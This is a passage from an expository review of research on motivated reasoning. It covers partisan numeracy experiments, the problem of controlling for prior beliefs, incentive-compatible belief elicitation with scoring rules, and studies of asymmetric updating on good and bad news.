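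Kahan objected to some of these studies in emails that Andrew Gelman's statistics blog published as *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018). He told Ballarini and Sloman that their sample differed from his in size and in how widely its members varied in numeracy and ideology. The objection is reasonable because a small sample with few highly numerate conservatives provides little evidence about that group.

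Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to meet it. They tested 2,355 people from AmeriSpeak, a panel that recruits a random sample of US households, after one of the original authors agreed that the panel was representative enough. Participants read a table about one of five topics, including gun control. They were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, and this advantage was almost exactly the same at every level of numeracy. For gun control alone, the advantage was 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half, the reverse of the original pattern, though this difference could be due to chance.

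Yu and Opfer ran the task with 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and asked them beforehand what effect they expected the gun ban or the cream to have. Numeracy increased the effect of prior attitude but not that of political identity, including on the skin cream problem, where it is hard to see what identity people would be protecting. This favours the explanation based on expectations, but the analysis was exploratory and some of its results are odd. On the skin cream problem, people were right 61 percent of the time when the data contradicted their expectation and 37 percent when the data matched it, which neither explanation predicts.

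### Does a motive show in the weight people give evidence?

In a blog post, *Proof of ideologically motivated reasoning*, Kahan defends these designs in Bayesian terms. He argues that motivated reasoning occurs when people's political commitments determine the likelihood ratio they give to new evidence. An experimenter can therefore test for it by changing only which side the same evidence helps and checking whether people weigh it differently.

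Kahan's example is *They Saw a Protest*, a 2012 experiment in which participants acted as jurors and watched a video of a demonstration. Half were told that the protesters opposed abortion and were outside a clinic, and the rest that they supported gay rights and were outside a military recruitment centre. The cause determined whether liberals or conservatives reported seeing protesters block and scream at bystanders. Kahan points out that the design can show bias on both sides without establishing that the two sides care equally about their causes.

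But a report of what happened in a video is a posterior, which combines the weight of the images with what the viewer expected. Suppose a viewer thinks that protesters block the entrance at 60 percent of abortion clinic protests and 30 percent of recruitment centre protests. The video is unclear, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of blocking. At the clinic, her odds become 3:2 × 1.5 = 9:4, or 69 percent. At the recruitment centre, they become 3:7 × 1.5 = 9:14, or 39 percent. She'll probably report blocking in one case and not in the other, although she gave the images the same weight both times. A viewer with the opposite expectations will do the reverse.

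So Kahan's definition describes a real difference between a motive and a prior, but the design doesn't measure it. Even a researcher who recovered the likelihood ratios would need to know why the ratios varied with politics, since people in different parties may trust different sources.

The definition suggests better tests. If identity sets the weight directly, partisans should disagree about evidence on a new issue where they have no prior beliefs, although general views about, say, regulation can give people a prior on almost anything. A more useful case is a conservative who believes that gun bans reduce crime. She should tend to misread the table as showing an increase in crime if identity drives her errors, and a decrease if her expectations do.

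### Controlling for measured priors

In *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand note that experiments on politically motivated reasoning often confound political identity with prior factual beliefs. Many researchers try to separate directional motives from prior beliefs by measuring priors and including them in a regression, which in effect compares people with different politics who reported the same prior. When Stagnaro and colleagues added this control, the advantage from a politically welcome answer fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Agreement with the person's prior belief had a separate effect of about 6 points.

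This is some evidence that identity matters beyond the prior, but a noisy measure removes only part of the prior's influence. Suppose that prior beliefs cause the entire partisan gap. Let r be the correlation between political identity and the true prior, and let ρ be the reliability of the survey question, meaning the share of the variation in its answers that reflects the true prior. If effects are linear and the errors are random, the share of the identity effect that remains after the control is

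(1 − ρ) / (1 − r²ρ)

With r = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, 57 percent of the effect remains, and an analyst might attribute it to a motive that doesn't exist. In Stagnaro and colleagues' data, 87 percent remained. With the same r, noise alone could leave that much only if the reliability were about 0.17, very low even for a single survey question. Random error seems unlikely to explain the whole result, but the question may have failed to measure something systematic, such as how confident people were.

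Controlling for priors can also hide a motive, because past wishes may have shaped the priors. If the motive acted only through the priors, as in Little's equivalence result, the regression would show no remaining effect. Controlling for priors can therefore overstate or understate the role of motives, and we can't tell which from the size of the remaining effect. At best, that effect estimates whether identity affects how people handle the new evidence, given their priors.

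### The evidence on climate change

Druckman and McGrath conclude that there is "scant evidence" of motivated reasoning in the studies they review on climate change beliefs, which are a standard example of it. They argue that most of the data would look the same if people wanted accurate beliefs and disagreed about which sources were credible. They don't claim that motivated reasoning is rare. To establish a directional motive, a researcher would have to show that people had a directional goal and that it affected how they evaluated the information.

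In one experiment, Bolsen and Druckman told people about the scientific consensus on climate change. Belief in human-caused warming rose among Democrats and among less knowledgeable Republicans, but not among more knowledgeable Republicans. That last group may have resisted an unwelcome conclusion, or they may have trusted climate scientists less to begin with.

Backlash is also ambiguous. Zhou gave Republicans one of eight messages in favour of government action on climate change, and three reduced their support. The readers may have thought of counterarguments because they disliked the conclusion. But Druckman and McGrath note that people who think a message is meant for an audience with opposing interests can reasonably take it as a reason to do the opposite.

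They give more credit to the experiment on the US energy law because it is one of the few that varied people's goals. In that experiment, party endorsements stopped mattering once people had to justify their position on the law. But this doesn't settle the matter, because asking people to justify a position may make them read the description more carefully, which would leave less for them to infer from the endorsement.

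### Questions to ask of a study

In *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026) gave people in Austria, Germany and the UK a quiz about news on topics such as immigration and climate change. They measured motivated reasoning by how much more often people answered correctly when the correct answer fit their existing position than when it conflicted with it. In a second round, participants saw an imperfect report of the correct answer and could revise their own. Participants were less likely to give up an answer that fit their position, which Cefala and colleagues take as a sign that people discount unfavourable news.

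1. What could someone with no preference infer from the difference between the versions? A person who thinks immigration raises crime has a reason to believe a news item that says so. Cefala and colleagues' model gives everyone the same prior that an item is true, so it attributes the gap to preference by assumption.

2. Did the researchers measure people's beliefs beforehand, including how sure they were? Suppose the report in the second round is right 80 percent of the time. Someone who was 90 percent sure of their first answer should drop to 69 percent after a contrary report and keep the answer. Someone who was 70 percent sure should drop to 37 percent and switch. If people are surer of answers that fit their position, they'll revise those answers less often without any motive.

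3. Did participants rate the evidence or report a belief? Bardolph and Coulson (2017), in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, had 124 students read arguments on issues such as animal testing and school uniforms. The students rated arguments for their own side as better, yet on average their opinions moved towards whichever side the arguments supported. Biased ratings are therefore weak evidence that people failed to learn.

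4. Does the study include people whose wishes and expectations point in different directions? A supporter of strict climate policy who expects warming to be severe may still hope it will be mild. Survey items about a person's position on an issue often combine the wish and the expectation, and then the analysis can't separate them either.

5. Would participants give the same answer if they had something to lose by being wrong? A Republican can read the gun table correctly and still choose the answer that suits the party. In the data, this looks the same as a misreading.

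## Paying people to report what they believe

People lose nothing by misreporting their beliefs in a survey, so they can use their answers to show support for their party, which political scientists call expressive responding. Researchers can discourage this by paying people more the closer their answers are to the truth. For multiple-choice questions, they can pay for each correct answer. For probabilities and estimates, they need a payment formula, and a badly chosen one rewards people for exaggerating.

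### Probabilities, medians and quartiles

Suppose a researcher asks people how likely it is that crime fell in a certain city, and awards each person points equal to the percentage they gave to the true outcome. Someone who thinks a fall is 70 percent likely can expect 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 points for reporting 70 percent, but 70 points for reporting 100 percent.

Under a proper scoring rule, the expected payment is highest when people report their true belief. The most common one is the quadratic rule. For a reported probability q, it pays

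100 × (1 − (1 − q)²) points if the claim is true, and 100 × (1 − q²) points if it is false.

| Report | Points if true | Points if false | Expected points for someone who believes 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 91 | 51 | 79 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 19 | 75 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 0 | 70 |

Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides, proves that truth pays best by setting the derivative of the expected payment to zero. Rearranging the formula shows the same thing. For someone with belief p, the expected payment is

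100 × (1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²)

and only the last term depends on the report. A false report therefore costs 100 times the square of the distance from the truth. Being off by 0.2 costs 4 points, and being off by 0.1 costs only 1.

For a question with a numerical answer, such as the murder rate in a given year, researchers often want the median of a person's beliefs, the number they think the answer is equally likely to be above or below. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler 2020), an experiment on trust in political news, pays 100 points minus the distance between the guess and the correct answer. Raising a guess by one unit gains a point if the answer is higher and loses a point if it is lower, so people maximize their expected points by guessing their median. The payment can't fall below zero, so this holds only if people are sure their guess is within 100 units of the answer.

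Unequal penalties give the quartiles. For the upper quartile, Thaler deducts 3 points for each unit by which the answer exceeds the reported bound, and 1 point for each unit by which it falls short. Raising the bound by one unit gains 3 points if the answer is higher and loses 1 if it is lower. The expected gain and loss balance when the answer has a 25 percent chance of being higher. Swapping the penalties gives the lower quartile. With the median and both quartiles, a researcher can see how sure people are as well as what they think.

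### Paying in chances of a prize

These calculations assume that people care only about the average payment, but many would accept a lower average to avoid a low payment. Suppose the quadratic rule pays in dollars, and a person's satisfaction grows with the square root of the money. If this person thinks an event is 70 percent likely, they do best to report about 65 percent, so the researcher would underestimate their confidence.

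Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, avoid this problem by paying participants in chances of winning a fixed prize. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the participant wins if the squared error of their report is smaller than that number. Someone who reports 70 percent has a 91 percent chance of the prize if the claim is true and a 51 percent chance if it is false. Since participants either win the prize or don't, anyone who prefers winning should want the highest overall chance of it, however much they dislike risk.

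Participants do have to combine the chances correctly, for example by treating a 70 percent chance of facing a 91 percent lottery and a 30 percent chance of facing a 51 percent one as a 79 percent chance of winning. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, an earlier version of their paper, Hossain and Okui (2009) cite an experiment by Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink in which people paid in lottery tickets were further from risk neutrality than people paid in money. In Hossain and Okui's own experiment, though, reports of known probabilities were more accurate under the binarized rule than under the quadratic rule in money.

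A method that Edi Karni published in 2009, and that others had described earlier, requires less of participants. They choose between a bet on the claim and a lottery with a stated chance of the same prize. Researchers often present this as a list:

| Row | Bet | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | $8 if the claim is true | $8 with a 60 percent chance |
| 70 | $8 if the claim is true | $8 with a 70 percent chance |
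| 80 | $8 if the claim is true | $8 with an 80 percent chance |

The full list has a row for every percentage. Participants say where they would switch from the bet to the lottery, and the computer picks one row and carries out their choice. Someone who believes 70 percent but switches at 90 keeps a bet they think has a 70 percent chance of winning, even in rows where the lottery offers a better chance. Both options offer the same prize, so attitudes to risk don't matter, and nobody has to combine chances across rows. Healy notes in *Explaining the BDM* that the method requires only that people never choose a gamble that is plainly worse than another. But the list has weaker incentives. Switching at 90 instead of 70 lowers the chance of winning by 2 percentage points, compared with 4 for the same error under the binarized rule.

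A similar list finds a person's median without the absolute-error formula. In each row, participants choose between a 50 percent chance of the prize and getting the prize if the answer is below a given number, which rises from row to row. *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy's web page of ready-made questions, recommends the simpler method of paying for any guess within a set distance of the answer. But this method finds the range that a person thinks most likely to contain the answer, which may not include the median, so it doesn't suit a design that needs a number the person thinks the answer is equally likely to be above or below.

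### When people see the payoffs

A scoring rule can be proper in theory and still make reports less accurate. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule by telling students in Pittsburgh the chance that a computer would pick a red urn over a blue one, such as 2 in 10, and then asking them to report that chance. An accurate report gave the best chance of winning an $8 prize, and the researchers told all the students this. About 60 students took part in each version of the experiment, for ten rounds.

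| What participants learned about the payoffs | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the chance wasn't 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning for each possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator that combined the chances | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A description of the payment procedure, without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that accurate reports were best | 21.7% | 20.3% |

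Students who saw the exact payoffs tended to move their reports towards 50 percent. For someone who knows that the chance of red is 80 percent, reporting 70 instead lowers the chance of winning the prize from 96 to 91 percent if the urn is red and raises it from 36 to 51 percent if it is blue. The overall chance falls only from 84 to 83 percent, so the trade can look attractive. One student wrote that sticking to 50 percent guaranteed a 75 percent chance of the prize.

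In another version, students weren't given numbers at the start but saw the payoffs from their own reports after each round. False reports rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two. When Danz and colleagues removed the question about beliefs and simply offered people the pairs of lotteries, most didn't choose the pair with the best overall chance.

This matters for studies of motivated reasoning because a pull towards 50 percent makes people with opposite beliefs look more alike. Danz and colleagues estimate that when the known chance was 20 or 80 percent, the average report lay about 29 percent of the way to the middle. If Democrats believed a claim at 80 percent and Republicans at 20, the same pull would produce reports of about 71 and 29, shrinking the gap from 60 points to about 43 even though no one's beliefs had changed. The pull can also look like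 conservatism in updating. When students updated on draws from the urn and the correct answer was well away from 50 percent, those who saw the payoffs reported exactly 50 percent about four times as often as those who didn't.

The distortion can change what a study finds. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which men had been more confident than women of winning an addition contest. Without the payoff numbers, men put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women who performed equally well. With the payoff numbers, the difference was 4 points and could have been due to chance.

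*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, 2025) reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull to the centre. New experiments have given mixed results. In *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, Healy and Kagel had people answer alone and in pairs, and read the pairs' messages for signs that they were reporting something they didn't believe. When the known chance was 60 percent, 97 percent of individuals reported it correctly under the binarized rule and 92 percent did so with the list. Eight of 61 pairs under the binarized rule and three of 61 with the list gave at least one report that differed from a belief they had stated in the chat. Healy and Kagel suspect that the Pittsburgh screen, which had a slider and payoffs that changed as people moved it, caused some of the errors.

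They also tried an improper rule that pays 100 percent for the boldest correct report. When the known chance was 60 percent, the best report under this rule was 100, yet 90 percent of individuals still reported 60. People may report accurately mostly because it is the obvious thing to do, rather than because of the payment formula. This is more reassuring for questions about urns than for questions about politics, where people have a reason to say something other than what they believe.

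Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, found that revealing the payoffs of the bet-or-lottery method also increased false reports, because participants misunderstood them. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared the binarized rule and the bet-or-lottery method with simply asking people, without payment for accuracy. Both methods made reports less accurate, the binarized rule more so, and both took participants more time and effort.

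Healy and Kagel recommend using the list, explaining it only in the instructions, and telling people that reporting truthfully maximizes their expected earnings. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about a payment rule that works best when people can't see how it works, and suggest asking for less precision. A researcher who only needs to know whether someone thinks a claim is more than 30 percent likely can ask that directly. For a study of partisan beliefs, it seems sensible to include a few questions with known answers, paid under the same rule, to measure any tendency to answer towards the middle.

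### Paying partisans for correct answers

Political scientists have mostly used simpler payments. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, asked Americans factual questions on which the parties tend to differ, such as whether unemployment had risen under a particular president. They offered some participants, chosen at random, money or entries in a prize draw for correct answers. This cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. In one experiment, they also paid a smaller amount for "don't know", and the gap shrank by about 80 percent.

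Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot Be Serious*, found something similar in two nationally representative surveys about the economy. Paying respondents for correct answers reduced the partisan gap, and so did an on-screen appeal to answer accurately. Their explanation is that many people treat a factual question about the economy as a request for their opinion of the president, unless prompted otherwise.

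Some partisans give answers they can see are wrong. In *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* (2018), Schaffner and Luks showed people unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and Donald Trump's in 2017, and asked which showed more people. The Obama crowd was plainly larger, but 15 percent of Trump voters chose the other photograph, compared with 2 percent of Hillary Clinton's voters.

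Later studies suggest that expressive responding accounts for less of the partisan gap than the 2015 results implied. Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior*, let people look up information before answering. Payment narrowed the gap in answers only modestly and had no effect on partisan differences in where people looked. Graham and Yair, in *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud*, used several methods to discourage insincere answers and found little sign that Republicans who called the 2020 election fraudulent didn't believe it.

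### Why payment changes answers

A smaller partisan gap when people are paid could mean that they stopped cheering for their party, that they tried harder, or that the wish to be right weakened a motive that had been distorting their beliefs.

Suppose a Democrat thinks there is a 55 percent chance that unemployment fell under a Republican president, but gets 10 cents' worth of satisfaction from answering that it rose. If a correct answer pays 50 cents, saying "fell" is worth 27.5 cents on average and saying "rose" is worth 22.5 + 10 = 32.5 cents, so she will still say "rose". She switches only if a correct answer pays more than a dollar. If she were 90 percent sure that unemployment fell, she would switch for anything above 12.5 cents. So a gap that survives a small payment may still include some cheering, mainly from people who don't know much.

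Paying for "don't know" can identify these people. If it pays 35 cents, the uncertain Democrat will choose it. But someone who gets nothing from cheering and sincerely thinks one answer is 60 percent likely will choose it too, because a guess is worth only 30 cents to them. If Democrats leaned 60–40 one way and Republicans 60–40 the other, both groups would say "don't know", and the data would not show a real difference in belief. This may explain some of the 80 percent reduction.

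In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) paid Americans to judge correctly whether political headlines were true. Payment reduced partisan bias by about 30 percent, mainly because people became more willing to accept true headlines that favoured the other party. They may have already believed those headlines and now had a reason to admit it, or they may have thought about them for longer and changed their minds. If payment makes people think harder, they should also take longer over questions that have nothing to do with party and answer them more accurately, so researchers who pay for accuracy should include such questions.

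The timing of the offer could help separate these possibilities. If researchers announce the payment only after people have read the evidence, it can reduce cheering but can't change how they read, whereas an earlier announcement can do both. The difference between the two conditions would estimate the payment's effect on reading, though this would combine extra effort with weaker motives. Repeating the comparison with neutral material could help estimate how much effort contributes.

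Even a perfect payment rule would establish only that an answer is sincere. It can't separate Little's motivated reader from the equivalent Bayesian with a different prior, because both hold the same belief and expect to earn most by reporting it. Peterson and Iyengar's conclusion that their results support motivated reasoning is therefore stronger than the payments can justify. People who sincerely trust different news sources will also read different sources and form different beliefs, and paying them to be right gives them no reason to consult a source they think is wrong.

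### Stakes that are too small

Payments in belief experiments are often tiny. In Thaler's experiment, each point adds 0.1 percent to the chance of winning $10, so a point is worth one cent. Under the quadratic rule, shifting a report by 4.5 percentage points loses 100 × 0.045² = 0.2 points, or about a fifth of a cent. The prize would have to be about $5,000 for the same shift to cost a dollar.

At these stakes, even a slight desire to cheer for one's party is enough to change reports. Someone who gets a tenth of a cent's worth of satisfaction from each percentage point in their party's favour would do best to shift their report 5 points in that direction. A small partisan difference in paid reports therefore may not reflect a difference in belief. Similarly, if a small payment fails to change people's answers, people may believe their answers or may not care about a fraction of a cent.

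Healy shows that, among rules that pay in chances of winning a single prize, the quadratic rule has the largest guaranteed penalty for small departures from the truth. Another rule can penalize them more at some beliefs only by penalizing them less at others. A different formula therefore won't solve the problem of weak penalties for small misreports, and the remaining options are to raise the prize or ask coarser questions.

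### Stakes in the event itself

A payment rule can also fail because participants care about the event for other reasons. Suppose an experimenter promises someone $10 if a claim turns out to be true, then asks how likely it is and uses the binarized rule to award another $10 prize. The participant thinks the claim is 70 percent likely to be true, and again their satisfaction grows with the square root of the money they take home. If the claim is true, they already have $10, so the second $10 adds less satisfaction than it would if they had nothing. They therefore do best to report about 49 percent, which improves their chance of winning the prize if the claim is false. This hedging can make a person who wants a claim to be true look pessimistic about it, which could cancel out real wishful thinking in their reports.

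In this example, the bet-or-lottery list also gives 49 percent. Hossain and Okui cite a proof by Karni and Safra that no scoring rule can recover the probability when a person has a stake in the event, unless the researcher knows exactly how that person values money. But people who think of the payments as a small addition to their savings have little reason to hedge. If the participant in the example also counted $1,000 of savings, they would report almost exactly 70 percent.

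Experimenters can remove most of the incentive to hedge by tossing a coin at the end to decide whether to pay the promised bonus or the reward for accuracy. Because participants never receive both, they can't use one payment to insure against losing the other. The coin toss doesn't prevent hedging against stakes outside the experiment, as when a candidate's supporter bets on the opponent so that a defeat will bring some consolation.

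A related problem is that paying people to report their confidence in a choice can distort the choice itself. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, study which questions about a choice researchers can reward people for answering without causing this distortion. Suppose a participant picks one of four answers to a quiz question, then reports the chance that it is correct and is rewarded for the report under the quadratic rule. She thinks the best answer is 40 percent likely to be correct and the worst 5 percent. If she picks the best answer and reports honestly, she can expect 76 points for her report. If she picks the worst and reports 5 percent, she can expect about 95. Unless the quiz pays enough for correct answers, she earns more by choosing an answer she is nearly sure is wrong.

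## Giving good and bad news of known accuracy

Once people have a reason to report their beliefs honestly, an experimenter can give them evidence of known strength and check whether they treat good and bad news alike. Participants first estimate the probability of a claim they would like to be true. The experimenter then gives them a signal, tells them how often such signals are right, and asks for a new estimate. Because the prior and the likelihood ratio are known, Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior each person should report.

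Many later studies follow the design in *Managing Self-Confidence* (Mobius, Niederle and colleagues, 2011). University students had four minutes to answer up to 30 IQ questions online. Each student then reported the chance that they had scored in the top half, using the bet-or-lottery method with a $3 prize. A computer then chose between two imaginary robots with equal probability. "Wise Bob" always reported correctly whether the student was in the top or bottom half, and "Joke Bob" answered at random, so the report was right 75 percent of the time. The students received four independent reports and stated their belief again after each one.

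### Measuring the response to a signal

Researchers usually analyse these answers with a regression in log odds, adapted from one that David Grether used in 1980:

after good news: log odds of posterior = δ × log odds of prior + β₁ × log L

after bad news: log odds of posterior = δ × log odds of prior − β₂ × log L

L is the likelihood ratio of a good signal. If signals are right 75 percent of the time, L is 0.75/0.25 = 3, and a bad signal has a likelihood ratio of 1/3. For a Bayesian, δ, β₁ and β₂ all equal 1. Values of β₁ and β₂ below 1 indicate conservatism, and a δ below 1 means that people treat their priors as if they were closer to 50 percent. If β₁ is larger than β₂, people respond more to good news than to bad.

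Suppose someone who starts at 50 percent goes to 70 percent on good news, but only down to 35 percent on bad news.

| | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Reported belief | 70% | 35% |
| Belief under Bayes' rule | 75% | 25% |
| Change in log odds | +0.85 | −0.62 |
| Change under Bayes' rule | +1.10 | −1.10 |
| Responsiveness | 0.77 | 0.56 |

This person updates too little on both kinds of news, but especially on bad news. One good signal and one bad signal should cancel out, but they would leave this person at 56 percent.

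### Studies that disagree

Mobius and colleagues analysed 656 students, excluding those who ever moved their belief in the wrong direction or never moved it. Responsiveness was 0.37 for good news and 0.30 for bad, a statistically significant difference. At those rates, a student who started at 50 percent would move to 60 percent after good news and 42 percent after bad. Among the 224 students who received two good and two bad reports, confidence rose by an average of 4.8 percentage points, although the reports cancelled out.

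*The Good News-Bad News Effect* (Eil and Rao, 2011) also found an asymmetry when people received feedback on their intelligence and beauty. Participants followed Bayes' rule fairly closely after good news, but after bad news their updates were much less predictable and did not reflect the strength of the signal. *Belief updating* (Barron, 2020) notes that this asymmetry appeared for beauty but not for IQ. Ertac (2011) instead found that people gave more weight to bad news about their performance.

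Barron's own experiment put money at stake instead of self-image. 222 people in London and Berlin judged which of two urns a computer was drawing balls from. One urn held five blue balls and three red, and the other held five red and three blue. Barron told participants the prior probability of the mostly blue urn, which ranged from 1/6 to 5/6, and then showed them five draws. Some participants were paid £10 if the computer was using the mostly blue urn and 10 pence if it was using the other, while the rest were paid 10 pence either way. People updated about as much as Bayes' rule requires, and having £10 at stake made no detectable difference.

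Setting the priors also let Barron test for asymmetry without assuming that people follow Bayes' rule. If someone starts at 1/6 for the blue urn and sees a blue ball, they have as much reason to believe in the blue urn as they would have to believe in the red urn after starting at 1/6 for red and seeing a red ball. Anyone who treats good and bad news alike should therefore give the same answer in both cases. Barron made 45 comparisons of beliefs based on equivalent information, within and between the groups, and none showed a significant difference.

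*Good news and bad news are still news* (Coutts, 2018) studied self-image, money and neutral events together. Each of 326 participants at New York University judged four claims. Two were about dice rolls, one was that the participant had correctly estimated the temperature on a past day, and one was that they had scored in the top 15 percent on a quiz. For each claim, participants drew a token that determined whether they could win $80 if it was true. They then received three signals, each right two-thirds of the time. Coutts counted a claim as neutral if the participant couldn't win money from it and it didn't concern their own quiz score.

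| What the signal concerned | Response to a favourable signal | Response to an unfavourable signal |
|---|---|---|
| Own IQ rank (Mobius and colleagues) | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Own quiz rank, or a claim worth $80 (Coutts) | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Neutral claims (Coutts) | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Urn worth £10, stake and accuracy payments shown as one sum (Barron) | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| Urn worth £10, only accuracy payments shown (Barron) | 1.14 | 1.11 |
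| Urns worth the same (Barron) | 1.09 | 1.16 |

For the neutral claims and the equally valuable urns, "favourable" only means that the signal supported the claim or the mostly blue urn.

Barron counts three economics papers that found a stronger response to good news, three that found a stronger response to bad news, and five, including Barron's own, that found neither. Benjamin's 2019 review of errors in probabilistic reasoning also describes the evidence as mixed. Barron considers whether the kind of signal, the size of the priors or people's uncertainty about their priors might explain the disagreement, but none of these factors neatly separates the studies by result.

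One difficulty is that an IQ score and an urn differ in many ways besides how much people care about them. Drobner and Goerg (2021), in *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information*, addressed this by keeping the task the same and varying how relevant participants thought it was to their self-image. Participants updated more optimistically when they thought it was more relevant. Those who had received more bad signals also played down the task's relevance, which suggests another way to protect self-esteem. Kozakiewicz (2024), in *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, used a control condition designed to isolate the pleasure of holding a belief, and found a strong asymmetry in favour of good news.

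The asymmetry may also depend on whether participants expect to learn the truth. Bolte and Fan (2022), in *Motivated Mislearning*, cite a study by Drobner in which it was stronger when participants didn't expect to find out the answer at the end of the experiment. That makes sense if people find a flattering belief more attractive when they don't expect it to be disproved soon.

Some evidence of a motive also doesn't depend on how people update. Mobius and colleagues let students bid to learn for certain which half they were in, and about 9 percent placed a negative value on knowing. Less confident students were more likely to do so. Someone who wanted only accurate beliefs would have no reason to avoid free information.

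### Comparing with news that is neither good nor bad

In Coutts's experiment, people judging their own quiz score gave more weight to bad news than to good (0.83 against 0.59). The gap was even larger for the dice, at 0.82 against 0.48 for one roll and 0.89 against 0.40 for the other, and the $80 prize made no difference to it. For 30 percent of participants, the quiz claim was about another person's score, and they weighted good and bad news about equally (0.73 against 0.71). A researcher who compared only the two quiz groups could therefore be misled into concluding that people are pessimistic about themselves.

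Coutts suspects that the mix of signals caused much of this. Most of the claims were false, so 63 percent of the signals were negative. People gave less weight to whichever kind they had seen less often. In the final round, responsiveness was 0.31 to positive signals and 0.97 to negative ones among people who had received one positive and two negative signals. Among those who had received two positive and one negative, it was 0.86 to positive signals and 0.56 to negative ones. An experiment in which good news is rare may therefore show pessimism whether or not people care about the answer. Good news was also rarer in Ertac's experiment.

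Mobius and colleagues also had a neutral control. A month after the main experiment, some students returned and judged whether a robot had scored in the top half. The robot's chance of being in the top half roughly matched the student's earlier confidence, and the main comparison used students who saw the same sequence of signals both times.

| | Good news | Bad news | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
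| Own score | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Robot's score | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

Students responded about twice as much to news about the robot as to news about themselves. Mobius and colleagues take this as evidence that people update conservatively partly to protect their self-confidence. In their model, someone who enjoys believing in their own ability, but also has decisions to make, does best to discount all news somewhat and bad news more.

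The control is much less informative about asymmetry. The difference between the coefficients was the same for the robot as for the student, though smaller in proportion to the overall response. The comparison also uses only 160 updates, eight from each of 20 people. When Mobius and colleagues included everyone who had seen matching signals, the difference was 0.09 for students' own scores and about 0.15 for the robot's. In the later published version of *Managing Self-Confidence*, which draws on a series of experiments, they report that both biases were substantially weaker in an ego-free control.

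### The dispute over life events

Psychologists have mostly studied good and bad news about real risks. Tali Sharot and colleagues (2011) asked people to estimate their chances of misfortunes such as being robbed or developing Alzheimer's disease, told them how common each one was, and asked for a new estimate. People revised their estimates more when the news was good. Barron describes a near-consensus among psychologists that people update in this way. But Shah and colleagues (2016) argued that flaws in the method affected many of the studies. Garrett and Sharot (2017) replied that the finding holds despite those objections.

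Unlike a report from Wise Bob or Joke Bob, the frequency of an event in the population has no stated accuracy as a signal about the participant. It can even be hard to tell whether the frequency is good news. Suppose a careful driver thinks that 20 percent of people will have a serious car accident and that her own odds are half the average, so she puts her own chance at 11 percent. She then learns that the true average is 15 percent. This is good news, because accidents are less common than she thought, and her estimate should fall to 8 percent. But a researcher who only compares 15 with 11 will classify it as bad news and record that she refused to accept it.

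If most people think their risk is below average, such errors will mostly look like optimism. Researchers can avoid this mistake by also asking participants to estimate the average risk, but other flaws in a method may be harder to foresee.

A neutral control can reveal such flaws even if nobody has identified them. In *Optimism where there is none* (2022), Burton and colleagues ran the standard task with life events that were neither good nor bad, in three preregistered experiments with 300 participants in total. They analysed the answers with methods from earlier studies and still found the asymmetry that researchers had interpreted as optimism. This doesn't show that people are never optimistic about real risks, but to provide evidence of optimism, a study of desirable and undesirable events has to find more asymmetry than the same method produces with neutral ones.

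### Counting good news twice

People might also protect a belief by overestimating how much independent evidence supports it. To test this, Bolte and Fan gave participants a short IQ test and asked how likely they were to have scored in the top half. Two computer players, Ann and Bob, then each passed on a report about the result. Ann's report was right two-thirds of the time. Bob's was equally likely to be the same report or a separate one with the same accuracy. When Ann and Bob agreed, participants had to judge whether Bob had repeated Ann's report.

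The right answer depends on the prior. Someone who starts out 50 percent sure of being in the top half should see a 64 percent chance that Bob repeated the report. Someone who starts out 80 percent sure should say 61 percent after two good signals and 69 percent after two bad ones, because she would expect an independent second report to match a good first report more often than a bad one. So even without a directional motive, a confident person would think matching good signals were more likely to be independent than matching bad ones.

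In Bolte and Fan's experiment, people who saw two good signals thought the signals were about 4 percentage points more likely to be independent than people who saw two bad signals did, a difference that Bayes' rule couldn't explain. The difference disappeared in a control group, where the signals were about a ball that a computer had drawn, with a prior close to the participant's own confidence about the test. It should disappear there if a wish to have done well had caused it.

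But there was no significant asymmetry in people's final beliefs about their scores, which may be because the error has little effect on those beliefs. For someone who starts at 50 percent, two independent good signals should raise the belief to 80 percent, while a repeated one should raise it to 67. Shifting the chance they assign to independence by 4 points changes the final belief by only about half a point. Motivated errors of this kind could matter more for someone who sees the same story in dozens of places.

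### Signals about political facts

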